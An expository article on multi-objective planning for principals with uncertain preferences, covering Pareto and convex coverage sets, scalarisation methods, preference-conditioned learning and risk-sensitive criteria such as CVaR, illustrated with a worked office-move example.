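# Planning with several objectives and offering trade-offs to people with uncertain preferences

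## What does it mean to plan for someone whose priorities are unsettled?

Multi-objective planning is the search for a good course of action when each possible plan has several scores and improving one usually worsens another. The subject developed in operations research, the applied mathematics of running factories, transport and public services, and now also covers software agents that make plans for people. Such an agent can often work out what each plan would cost and how long it would take. It is less likely to have been told how much cost and time matter to the person who must live with the result, and that person may be unable to say.

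Suppose an agent is planning an office move for an office manager. The manager is the agent's principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf it plans. The agent has found five plans and scored each one out of ten, first for the money the plan saves and then for the staff time it keeps free for ordinary work: A (10, 2), B (8, 6), C (5, 7), D (2, 9) and E (4, 5). Each pair of scores is the plan's value vector, a list with one score for each objective.

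Plan E can be ruled out because B and C each save more money and keep more staff time. E is a dominated plan, meaning that another plan matches it on every objective and beats it on at least one. No other plan is dominated, since A saves the most money, D keeps the most staff time, and B and C each beat the other on one objective. The value vectors of these four plans make up the Pareto front. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the idea in 1896, though Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, traces it to Edgeworth fifteen years earlier.

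Discarding E requires the mild assumption that the principal never minds having more of either score. Miettinen cites a counterexample from a 1985 paper by Rosenthal, in which people usually like a forest to have more deer until the deer eat all the undergrowth. Nothing like that happens with money and staff time in the range of these plans, so E stays out.

The scores can't narrow the choice beyond these four plans, so picking one requires information about the principal. A utility function supplies it by turning a plan's value vector into one number that expresses how good the plan is for her. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. Each weight sets how much an objective counts, and by convention the weights add up to 1. With weight w on money and 1 − w on time, plan A gets 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w.

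| Plan | Money saved | Staff time kept | Weighted score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | w is above 2/3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w | w is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7 − 2w | never |
| D | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | w is below 1/3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 − w | never |

The boundaries come from setting neighbouring formulas equal. For D and B, 9 − 7w = 6 + 2w gives w = 1/3; for B and A, 6 + 2w = 2 + 8w gives w = 2/3. Moving from D to B gains 6 points of money and loses 3 points of time, so B is better than D when w is above 1/3, where a point of money is worth more than half a point of time. Moving from B to A gains only 2 points of money and loses 4 of time, so A is better than B only when w is above 2/3, where a point of money is worth more than two points of time.

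No plan dominates C, but no weight makes it best, because it outscores B only when w is below 1/4, where D outscores them both. Still, a principal who insists on at least 7 for staff time, and beyond that wants as much money as possible, will pick C. No weighted sum expresses that preference. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar case, in which a mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals although every weighted sum favours a site with only one. The plans an agent has to keep therefore depend on what it may assume about the utility function. Researchers call a set of plans a coverage set if it contains a best plan for every utility function the principal might have.

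### Four ways for a preference to be unsettled

If the agent knew the office manager's utility function, it could pick the plan without further input. It may be unable to do this for four different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

In the mildest case, the agent doesn't know the person's priorities. The manager may know that a point of staff time is worth three points of money to her (w = 1/4, hence D), but nobody has asked. Or the weight may not exist yet but will soon. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. Once the day's price is known, the system can calculate which plan is best.

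Planners also differ in how much they know about a user's preferences. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a planner that knows nothing about them from one that knows which attributes matter and has a probability distribution over their weights. Its example is a business traveller who cares far more about the length of a flight than its price but could not state an exchange rate between them. In the office move, if an agent treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, D, B and A each have a one in three chance of being the best plan. If the agent then learns only that money matters more than time, D drops out and A becomes twice as likely as B to be best.

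Asking is less useful when the principal has not yet formed the preference. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision support, cites research on preference construction, which holds that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out at the moment of choice. The office manager may never have had to decide how much a lost afternoon of staff time matters. If pressed for a weight, she will give one, but she may have formed it only in response to the question. Roijers and colleagues add that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, which is why decision analysts normally present the alternatives before they ask about preferences. They give the example of a railway line that would make a city's transport more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Planners could price the view from the fall in house prices,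 but that makes people express what they care about in a way that is unnatural to them.

A fully formed preference can also have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues define a preference model as a relation between plans, and they allow for pairs in which neither plan is at least as good as the other. In a tie, by contrast, each plan is at least as good as the other, so a coin toss will do. The manager might be certain that B is better than C but, even after long thought, have no ranking of A against D (philosophers call such options incommensurable). Dominance also leaves A and D unranked, but only because it ignores the weights, whereas this manager has no weight to add.

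Preferences that an agent knows today may also change later. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of governments buying military equipment. A submarine may take more than ten years to build, and the government may change several times before it is finished. A new government can switch to another plan from a set computed earlier, although switching costs money in retraining and in winding production up or down. Sometimes the list of objectives changes as well. In another of the paper's examples, an agent controls city traffic with a single score for pollution until a map shows high pollution around a school. Pollution in sensitive places then needs its own score. In the office move, a budget cut that raises w from 1/2 to 3/4 changes the best plan from B to A. The agent can switch at once if it kept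 A, but has to plan again if it kept only B.

Disagreement between principals is a different problem from any of these. Suppose the finance director puts w at 0.8 and the head of personnel puts it at 0.2. Both have settled preferences, which the agent may know exactly. The finance director's best plan is A, and the head of personnel's is D. The agent could average the two weights to 0.5 and carry out B. But the head of personnel ranks B third, behind D and C, and averaging means deciding that the two people should count equally. Learning more about either of them would not justify that decision. Miettinen assumes a single decision maker or a unanimous group, and says that group decisions generally need negotiation and methods of their own.

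The opposite mistake is to treat one person's objectives as if they were rival people who vote or bargain over the plan. Hayes and colleagues object that the resulting compromise is not guaranteed to be good for the person, who may care far more about one objective than another, or about how the two combine. A firm or a council can still be a single principal if it has a way to make decisions.

### Before, after or during the search

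Operations researchers have long sorted their methods by when the agent learns about preferences. Hwang and Masud's *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (1979) distinguishes methods that gather preferences before planning, methods that gather them during planning, methods that gather them afterwards, and methods that use none. An agent with no preference information might take the plan nearest to the imaginary plan (10, 9), which has the best score on each objective. The nearest is B, about 3.6 points away. But this distance counts a point of money and a point of time as equal, so the method still assumes something about preferences.

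The usual way to settle preferences before the search is to fix the weights, a technique for which Miettinen cites papers by Gass and Saaty in 1955 and Zadeh in 1963. The agent then needs to run only one search, which gives one plan. This is the right approach when the weights are known, as when a mine sells its minerals at the day's prices. Some researchers think one number is always enough. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues do not deny that a conversion to one number may be possible in principle, but they object that in practice somebody has to supply it, often before anyone has seen what it leads to.

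Weights are also easy to misread because their effect depends on the units. If the agent records staff time on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equal weights lead it to choose D rather than B, though nothing about the plans or the manager has changed.

Hayes and colleagues argue that in practice engineers guess at the weights, look at the behaviour that results, and adjust the weights until it seems acceptable. Engineers then make a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government, and they examine only a few of the possible plans. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found some better ways of controlling the clutch. Two studies of one machine can't show how often this happens,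 but they do show that engineers can accept a result without noticing that a better one was available.

When the choice comes after the search, the agent first computes the plans that could be best, and the manager then compares A, B, C and D directly, without ever naming w. This takes more computation and, in larger problems, produces a set too big to read. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a user could find her preferred plan in a large set, so they search for a small set with a good chance of containing it. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats reducing the set, or pruning, as an approach in its own right. The menu is the set of plans that the agent finally shows the principal to choose from.

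Interactive methods collect preferences during the search. Köksalan, Wallenius and Zionts (2011), in a history of the field, date many of the important ones to the 1970s. In STEM (1971), the principal looks at a compromise plan and names an objective that may get worse so that others can improve. In Zionts and Wallenius's 1976 method, she compares pairs of plans, and the procedure infers weights that fit her judgements. With the office move, the agent might show the manager plan B and hear that it takes up too much staff time. It can reply that gaining one point on time would mean losing 3 on money (plan C), and gaining three would mean losing 6 (plan D). The manager can then decide whether she still wants to save staff time.

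A recent version replaces the formal questions with conversation. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses a language model to translate ordinary requests into settings for an optimiser, which then returns a new plan for comment. In simulations, the system could work with fewer candidate solutions, though with less consistent quality, and further rounds improved the results. The decision maker in those simulations was another language model, which judged plans by a hidden value function. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can discover a preference it does not know, but it provides little evidence about people whose preferences take shape as they talk. With such people, different starting points and styles of question may lead to different final plans, an older concern that Miettinen raises about interactive methods in general.

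Suppose the agent skips the questions and the display and carries out B. If a weighted sum describes the manager's preferences and w lies in the middle third, she loses nothing. In the worst case, where only staff time matters to her, she gets a plan worth 6 when D would have been worth 9. A menu of A, B and D removes that loss if she reads it, chooses well from it, and is not swayed by how the agent arranged it. Should an agent whose principal has unsettled priorities offer the menu, or carry out the one plan it rates highest?

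## How does a planner find the plans that could be best?

An agent needs a set of good plans before it can offer a menu or pick a favourite. In the office move, all five plans were already in a table, but agents rarely start with such a list. An agent that can take any of three actions in each of forty situations has more than ten billion billion possible plans. Planners therefore build good plans from parts, and most use the same mathematical model to do it.

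The model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the office move, a state might record which departments have moved and whether the new network works yet, and one action might be to hire movers for the weekend. Every step also brings a reward vector r with one number for each objective, here the money saved and the staff time kept during that step. A plan, which this literature calls a policy, fixes what the agent will do in each state. Its value vector is the average total reward:

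V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the plan, E is the average over the possible chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Such a model always has a plan that is at least as good as every other plan from every state if there is a single objective, but it may not if there are two, since one plan can be better on money and another on time.

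### Which set of plans is enough?

Roijers and colleagues think a planner should start from what it knows about a person's utility function and keep the plans that such a function could rank first, rather than assume that it should return the Pareto front, as many researchers do. Their utility-based approach assumes that the person will eventually turn each value vector into one number, if only implicitly while looking over the options. This assumption doesn't fit everybody, since a manager who has no ranking of A against D has no such utility function.

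Suppose the planner knows only that utility never falls when a score rises. It then needs a Pareto coverage set, a set P of undominated plans with this property:

For every possible plan π′, P contains a plan π such that V(π) dominates V(π′) or V(π) = V(π′).

In the office move, P is {A, B, C, D}. If the planner also knows that utility is a weighted sum, it can make do with a convex coverage set K:

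For every weight vector w, K contains a plan π such that w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for every possible plan π′.

Here w · V(π) is the plan's weighted score. K is {A, B, D}, because no weight makes C the best plan. But if the agent kept only K, a manager who insists on at least 7 for staff time would have to take D instead of C and lose 3 points on money.

Stronger assumptions shrink the set further. Roijers and colleagues mention work on fairness between objectives by Perny and others, who assume that if two plans have the same total, the one with more even scores is better. Only B remains under this assumption. A's scores add up to 12, so a plan scoring (6, 6) would be better than A, and B's (8, 6) dominates (6, 6). The same reasoning rules out C and D. But few principals would accept the assumption, because it requires a point of money and a point of time to be worth the same.

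Which plans could be best also depends on whether the agent may choose at random. If it tosses a coin between B and D, the average result is (5, 7.5), which equals C on money and beats it on time. A principal who cares only about averages therefore never needs C, whatever the shape of her utility function. The manager with a minimum of 7 can do even better with a lottery that picks B with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. Its average is (6, 7), which meets her minimum and beats C by one point on money.

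Roijers and colleagues show that this holds in general. Lotteries between neighbouring plans in the convex coverage set can produce any average on the line between them. No plan can lie beyond those lines, because it would score higher than every plan in the set for some weight, and the set by definition contains a best plan for every weight. The two plans have to be neighbours. For example, a coin toss between A and D averages (6, 5.5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

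| What the agent knows about utility | Lotteries allowed | No lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| It never falls when a score rises | A, B, D and lotteries between neighbours | A, B, C, D |

So the Pareto coverage set, which much of the literature treats as the standard answer, is necessary only in the bottom right-hand case, but that case is not rare. The office manager moves once, so she will keep either 6 or 9 points of staff time, never 7.5. If she meant her minimum to apply to the actual outcome, not the average, the second lottery fails to meet it two times in three. Roijers and colleagues add that it may be unethical to choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, whose managers don't want a plan that might empty the reservoir, even if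 it is optimal on average.

When a decision recurs, an agent can sometimes get the benefit of a lottery by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). A planner that considers only plans with one fixed action per state would miss the alternating plan and wrongly keep "always take the third action" as a candidate for the best plan.

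### Working backwards with sets of vectors

Planners with one objective usually work backwards from the end. Once they know the value of every state that could come next, they give the current state the highest available sum of immediate reward and average later value. This is the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. With several objectives there may be no highest sum, so the planner stores a set of vectors for each state:

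V(s) = prune { r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) }

The braces contain one vector for each combination of an action a and a choice of one vector v(s′) from each possible next state's set. The planner combines the chosen vectors, adds the immediate reward, and prunes the vectors it no longer needs.

*Model-Lite Planning*, by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, gives an example with two objectives, a low cost and a high chance of reaching a goal. The agent's first action costs 1 and leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and to state 2 with probability 0.8. In state 1 it can spend 50 and succeed for certain, or spend 10 and succeed half the time. In state 2 it can spend 30 for a 0.75 chance of success, or give up. Two options in each state make four combinations.

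| In state 1 | In state 2 | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 50 | Spend 30 | 1 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 |
| Spend 10 | Spend 30 | 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 |
| Spend 50 | Give up | 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Spend 10 | Give up | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The options that cost more are also more likely to succeed, so none of the four dominates another. If a different first action offered a 0.6 chance of success at a cost of 30, the planner would prune it, because the second row costs less and is more likely to succeed. A planner computing only a convex coverage set can also prune the third row. A lottery that picks the second row one time in three and the fourth row otherwise has the same average cost, 11, and a higher chance of success, 0.3. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull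 value iteration (2008) prunes in this stricter way at every state.

All four options begin with the same action, so the agent can take that action before knowing how the principal weighs cost against success. If the action happens to lead to state 2, the principal only has to decide whether a 0.75 chance of success is worth a cost of 30. Bryce and colleagues call this a multi-option plan and suggest that an agent with an undecided principal might prefer actions that keep the most options open.

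The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Two options in each of two states made four. If an earlier action could lead to either of two states with four options each, the planner would have to examine 16 combinations, then 256 one step earlier, and 65,536 one step before that. Pruning dominated plans doesn't always help. Suppose an agent earns either money or time at each of ten steps, and the points double from 1 at the first step to 512 at the last. It can choose in 1,024 ways. Each gives a different split between money and time, but the two always add up to 1,023, so no plan dominates another. With twenty steps, the Pareto front has more than a million plans. A convex coverage set for the same job needs only two plans, one that always takes money and one that always takes time.

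### Solving one-number problems in turn

A planner can avoid sets of vectors by turning the objectives into one number, which is called scalarisation. It then runs an ordinary solver and repeats the process with other settings. The simplest version tries evenly spaced weights, but it can miss a plan that is best only within a narrow range of weights. Roijers and colleagues remarked that covering the infinitely many possible weights with a finite number of runs would take some ingenuity.

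Optimistic linear support does this by choosing its weights one at a time. In the office move, the planner first finds D at w = 0 and A at w = 1. Their scores, 9 − 7w and 2 + 8w, cross at w = 7/15, where both plans score about 5.7. The planner solves for that weight next and finds B, which scores about 6.9. B's line meets D's at w = 1/3 and A's at w = 2/3. The solver finds nothing better at either point, so the planner can stop after five runs with a complete convex coverage set. This works because each plan's score is a straight line in w. The best known scores across all weights therefore form straight segments joined at corners, and a new line that rises above these segments anywhere must also rise above them at a corner or an end.

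The method is optimistic because it goes first to the corner where a missing plan could add the most. The first two runs establish that no plan can score more than 9 at w = 0 or more than 10 at w = 1. No plan can therefore score more than about 9.5 at w = 7/15, so the two plans found so far are at most 3.7 points short of the best there. After the third run, the largest possible shortfall is below 0.9. A planner that has to stop early can therefore bound the loss for any principal with a weighted-sum utility.

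The ε-constraint method can find C, which this search always misses. The planner maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. With no minimum on staff time, the plan that saves the most money is A, which keeps 2 points of time. Requiring more than 2 points gives B, more than 6 gives C, and more than 7 gives D. No plan keeps more than 9, so five runs recover the whole front. Each further objective needs its own minimum, which multiplies the number of combinations to try.

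Allowing lotteries changes the answer here too. If average staff time must be at least 7, a solver that can randomise returns the mixture of B and D that averages (6, 7) and again leaves out C. Roijers and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Feinberg and Shwartz showing that such a plan never needs more random actions than it has constraints.

The Chebyshev method also reaches C. The planner measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal point, here (10, 9), on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the plan by the larger result. The lowest score is best. With weights of 0.3 on money and 0.7 on time, A scores 4.9, B 2.1, C 1.5 and D 2.4, so the planner picks C. Perny and Weng showed in 2010 that every plan on the Pareto front is best for some choice of weights, provided the planner adds a small term that breaks ties against dominated plans. These weights steer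 the search towards one part of the front and are not exchange rates, so a manager who says that a point of time is worth two of money has not told the agent which weights to use.

Chebyshev scores also don't add up over time, as Roijers and colleagues show with a two-step plan. The first step earns (0, 3) and the second earns (3, 0), so the plan reaches the ideal point of (3, 3). A planner that scored each step separately would record a shortfall of 3 both times and reject the plan. The ordinary Bellman equation depends on adding up scores step by step, so Perny and Weng used linear programming instead.

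### Searching only where good plans might be

A planner can also save work by ignoring most of the states. Heuristic search starts from the current state and expands outwards, using a quick estimate of what finishing would require from any state it hasn't examined. Bryce and colleagues adapted LAO*, Hansen and Zilberstein's 2001 single-objective algorithm, so that each state holds a set of vectors. Some belong to complete plans and others to partial plans with an estimated remainder. The search extends every partial plan that no other option dominates, then updates the sets on the way back to the start.

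If the planner's estimates never overstate a partial plan's remaining cost or understate its chance of success, the planner can safely drop the plan as soon as a complete plan dominates its estimate. In the example above, a partial plan that will cost at least 30 on average and succeed at most 70% of the time is not worth extending, because a complete plan offers a 70% chance of success for 27.

But every estimate adds another vector to the sets the search is supposed to keep small. Bryce and colleagues therefore kept one estimate per state, for the cost of certain success, and stopped the search once some option reached a chosen probability of success. They acknowledge that the search can miss plans because of these shortcuts. Even without shortcuts, an agent that can't fully observe its state can't in general know whether it has found every option, because a longer search might always find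 one slightly more likely to succeed.

### Training one network for every preference

All these methods assume the planner knows the transition probabilities and rewards. An agent without that knowledge has to learn by trial and error, and training a separate policy for each trade-off makes poor use of its experience. Since about 2012, researchers have instead trained a single network that takes the principal's weights as an extra input. The weights vary at random during training, and afterwards the principal can enter any weights and get a policy for them at once. The early networks used weighted sums, so they couldn't find a plan like C.

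Reymond and colleagues replaced the weights with a target. Their network receives the current state, the total the agent should earn on each objective from now on, and the number of steps left. It is trained by classification on the agent's past episodes. If an action was followed by a total of (5, 7), that action is the correct label for a target of (5, 7). To find better plans, the agent takes one of the best results so far as its target, raises it on one objective by a modest random amount, and tries to reach it. It then stores the new episode and makes room by removing episodes whose results are dominated or closely resemble others.

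Researchers usually compare such systems by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a set of plans dominates. For the office move, the four plans on the front dominate an area of 61, measured from (0, 0), and removing C reduces it to 58. Another measure is the utility of the best plan for each weighted sum, averaged over all weighted sums with every w equally likely. This average is 7.83 with or without C. Which measure is more relevant depends on what the agent may assume about the principal.

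Reymond and colleagues tested their network on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine must use more fuel to reach more valuable treasure. The front has ten points and curves inwards, so weighted sums miss the points in the middle. Over five training runs, the network averaged a hypervolume of 22,845. A method that trained separate policies averaged 22,437, even though it found only the two extremes of the front. The two differed much more in the largest gap between the true front and the plans found, which was 0.04 for the network and 0.67 for the other method. A principal who wanted a compromise would have found none among the second method's plans, though its hypervolume was within 2% of the network's. The network also handled an artificial problem with up to nine objectives, whereas the other method needed too much computation to run with more than five.

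Newer work returns to weights but gives up the weighted sum. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth form of the Chebyshev score:

u = −τ log Σ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ)

Here fₖ is the plan's score on objective k, Iₖ is the ideal score, and τ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, u approaches the ordinary Chebyshev score. When a problem is small enough to list every state in a table, they prove that each set of positive weights selects exactly one value vector on the Pareto front, and that each vector on the front can be selected by some set of weights. They also prove that a small change in the weights causes only a limited change in the result, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. A weighted sum lacks this stability. In the office move, the best plan jumps from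 D to B as w passes 1/3, which changes the money saved by 6 points.

Kubo and colleagues let the agent pick actions at random, so their front includes lotteries. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the ordinary Chebyshev score would then select a lottery instead of C. This lottery yields B about 62% of the time and D otherwise, for an average of about (5.7, 7.2). Their guarantees are therefore of little use to a principal who needs a definite plan.

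One algorithm improves a policy in rounds. In each round it calculates the current policy's value on each objective and uses those values to set temporary weights, giving more weight to whichever objective is furthest behind. It then improves the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version. After k rounds, the remaining loss of utility is at most a constant divided by k.

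For larger problems, Kubo and colleagues trained a neural-network version and compared it with five other methods on eight benchmark tasks, with eight training runs per task. It had the best average rank by hypervolume, 1.75, where 1 would mean first place on every task. A simpler method by the same team came second with 3.00, and the rest ranked between 3.75 and 4.25. The neural-network version also had the best average rank by expected utility, but its lead was small (3.12 against 3.38 for the runner-up), and the margins of error overlap.

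The results on individual tasks are more mixed than the averages. The new method had the highest hypervolume on three of the eight tasks and the highest expected utility on one. On Deep Sea Treasure, it reached about half the hypervolume of a method that trains a set of separate policies. On a lunar landing task, its expected utility was −8.6, while a network trained on plain weighted sums scored 12.1. The full method was hard to run stably on robot-control tasks with continuous actions, so the team tested only a partial version there. That version tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that learn without a model of their surroundings and came first among three methods that use one. The experiments support the claim that one network can cover much of a front, but an agent serving one particular principal may still do better with separate policies or weighted sums.

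### What an approximate set cannot promise

If the principal's utility function belongs to the family that the planner assumed, an exact coverage set contains a plan that is as good for her as any other. Most practical planners lack this guarantee because exact sets are too large or take too long to compute.

One common substitute is a set that contains, for every possible plan, a plan that is at most ε worse on any objective. In the office move, {A, B, D} is such a set for ε = 1 because B can stand in for C, saving more money and keeping only one point less of staff time. A principal with a weighted-sum utility loses at most ε by choosing from this set. For other utility functions, Reymond and colleagues cite a limit of εL√n, where n is the number of objectives and L is the most that utility can change when the scores move by one unit.

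That limit doesn't hold for a principal with a firm minimum, whose utility can drop by any amount when a score falls from 7 to 6.9. The manager who insists on at least 7 points of staff time can't accept B in place of C. She has to take D instead and loses 3 points of money, although the planner's tolerance was 1.

Errors can also build up during the search. Bryce and colleagues let one option replace another if each of its costs is at most 1 + ε times the other's. This keeps the sets of options to a manageable size, though computing them may still take exponential time. But the planner prunes at every step, so an option that gets replaced may itself have replaced a better one. With a tolerance of 10%, five rounds of pruning could in the worst case leave a plan with costs 61% higher than those of the plan first replaced. Bryce and colleagues left analyzing this error to later work.

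The loss is hard to measure with learned policies. The largest gap from the true front is a useful measure, but researchers can calculate it only for test problems whose front they already know. Hypervolume and average utility don't require the front, but they can be high even when one kind of principal does badly, as the submarine results show. Kubo and colleagues give proofs for small problems in table form, but say that the neural-network version may fail in ways they have not yet studied. A policy's scores may also be wrong. Given a target of 7 points of staff time, a target-conditioned network can produce a policy that delivers 6. If the agent puts the requested score on a menu without testing the policy, the manager may choose the plan for a score it doesn't deliver.

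## How does attitude to risk change which plan is best?

Planners usually score a plan by its average outcome, but two plans with similar averages can carry very different risks. Suppose one removal firm offers the office manager a guaranteed saving of £50,000, while another offers an even chance of saving £120,000 or nothing. The gamble saves £60,000 on average, so a planner that maximises the average will pick it. Many people would prefer the guaranteed £50,000, so an agent planning for them needs a scoring rule that takes account of risk.

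### Scoring a single gamble

The standard rule gives each outcome a utility and then averages the utilities. A common choice is exponential utility:

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

Here x is the saving and a is a positive number that sets how cautious the person is. The curve flattens as x grows, so each extra thousand adds less utility than the one before. Since the utilities themselves are hard to interpret, economists convert them into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble:

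CE = −(1/a) log E[exp(−ax)]

With a = 0.01, the average of exp(−ax) over the two outcomes is about 0.65, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 43, so the manager should take the sure 50. With a = 0.005, the certainty equivalent is about 51, so the gamble is slightly better. The two options are equally good at a ≈ 0.0057. The certainty equivalent is roughly the average minus a/2 times the variance, which gives 42 for a = 0.01 and 51 for a = 0.005.

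The value of a depends on the units, so an agent that records savings in pounds must use 0.00001 instead of 0.01. In terms of a bet, someone with a = 0.01 would barely accept an even chance of winning 96 units or losing 48.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share α of cases. Godbout and Durand (2025) write in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that banking regulation treats it as a gold standard. The gamble pays nothing in the worst half of cases, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. In the worst 80% of cases, 50% pay nothing and 30% pay 120, so the CVaR at α = 0.8 is 0.3 × 120/0.8 = 45. The sure saving is worth 50 at every level, so the gamble beats it only when α is above 6/7. An equivalent calculation lets a pessimist multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 0.8, the pessimist raises the chance of getting nothing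 from 50% to 62.5%, which again gives an average of 45.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more general rule, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of getting at least that improvement. For a gamble with two outcomes:

REU = u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

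If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p. With r(p) = p² and u(x) = x, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 120 = 30. The manager would also get 30 on average if she played the gamble twice and kept the worse result.

| Rule | Setting | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 60 | Gamble |
| Exponential utility | a = 0.005 | 51 | Gamble |
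| Exponential utility | a = 0.01 | 43 | Sure 50 |
| CVaR | α = 0.9 | 53 | Gamble |
| CVaR | α = 0.8 | 45 | Sure 50 |
| Risk-weighted utility | r(p) = p² | 30 | Sure 50 |

Under expected utility, the manager prefers the sure 50 because the first 50 matters more to her than the next 70. Buchak thinks a person can value every thousand equally and still reasonably give extra weight to how badly things might go. CVaR is a special case of her rule, with u(x) = x and r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

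### Planning step by step

Exponential utility makes planning easier because exp(−a(x + y)) = exp(−ax) × exp(−ay). What the agent has already saved multiplies the utility of every remaining option by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The agent can therefore work backwards, replacing each future state with its certainty equivalent, and still get the right value for the whole plan. If it discounts later rewards by γ per step, it has to replace a with aγ one step ahead, so the only thing it needs to know about the past is how much time has passed.

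Most utility functions require more memory. Suppose the manager's utility is the square root of her total saving. If she has saved nothing so far, the sure 50 is better than the gamble (expected utility 7.1 against 5.5). If she has already saved 500, the gamble is better (23.6 against 23.5). Her plan can still be consistent, but the agent must keep a running total of her saving to carry it out.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result that, under fairly general assumptions, the exponential certainty equivalent is the only measure of risk that depends solely on the probabilities of the final totals and also lets a planner work step by step. This includes the plain average and the worst case, which are its limits as *a* approaches zero and infinity, respectively.

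Some principals will dislike another consequence of this property. If the manager has a = 0.01 and refuses one gamble, she must also refuse a bundle of a hundred independent ones, even though the bundle averages 6,000 against a sure 5,000 and has less than a 5% chance of paying below 5,000. Under CVaR at α = 0.8, each gamble is worth 45 but the whole bundle is worth about 5,790. An agent using CVaR would therefore turn down all hundred gambles if it considered them one at a time, but accept them all if it considered them together.

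The same trouble can arise within a single plan. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given what has happened, the rest of the policy is still optimal. A policy chosen by CVaR may not be time consistent. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether the manager receives a rebate of 200. If she wins, the job is finished, but if she loses, she must choose between the sure 50 and the gamble.

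The manager's agent uses CVaR with α = 0.5. Before the toss, the worst half of cases are exactly those in which she loses. Her average in those cases is 60 if she then gambles and 50 if she doesn't, so the best plan is to gamble after losing. But once she has lost, the agent evaluates her options over the worst half of the remaining cases. The gamble pays nothing in any of those, so the agent now prefers the sure 50. It would now abandon its own plan, even though its rule hasn't changed and the manager has learned only that she lost, which the plan allowed for.

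Buchak's rule can produce similar reversals. With r(p) = p² and u(x) = x, the manager is indifferent between the two plans before the toss, but after losing she values the gamble at only 30, so she takes the sure 50. If the gamble paid slightly more than 120, she would plan to take it and then refuse it after losing. With exponential utility and a = 0.01, she prefers the sure 50 both before the toss and after losing.

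An agent can avoid the reversal by sticking to its original plan, but it needs a way to remember what that plan was for. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, describe a method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, based on this formula:

CVaR = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(Z − b, 0)] }

Z is the total saving and b is a target. For any fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall from it. In the example, 120 is a suitable target. After losing the toss, the manager would fall short of it by 60 on average with the gamble and by 70 with the sure saving, so the agent gambles as planned. The agent has to remember the target and the total saved so far.

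Another solution is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, starting from the end. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains agents with dynamic risk measures of this general kind, which guarantee that the policy remains optimal at later stages. But Moghimi and Ku object that such measures are difficult to interpret. In the example, the plan to gamble scores 0 after a lost toss, so before the toss it counts as an even chance of 0 or 200, which also scores 0. A single draw with the same final outcomes and probabilities would score 60. Few principals would want a plan's value to depend on how many stages it takes to learn the outcome.

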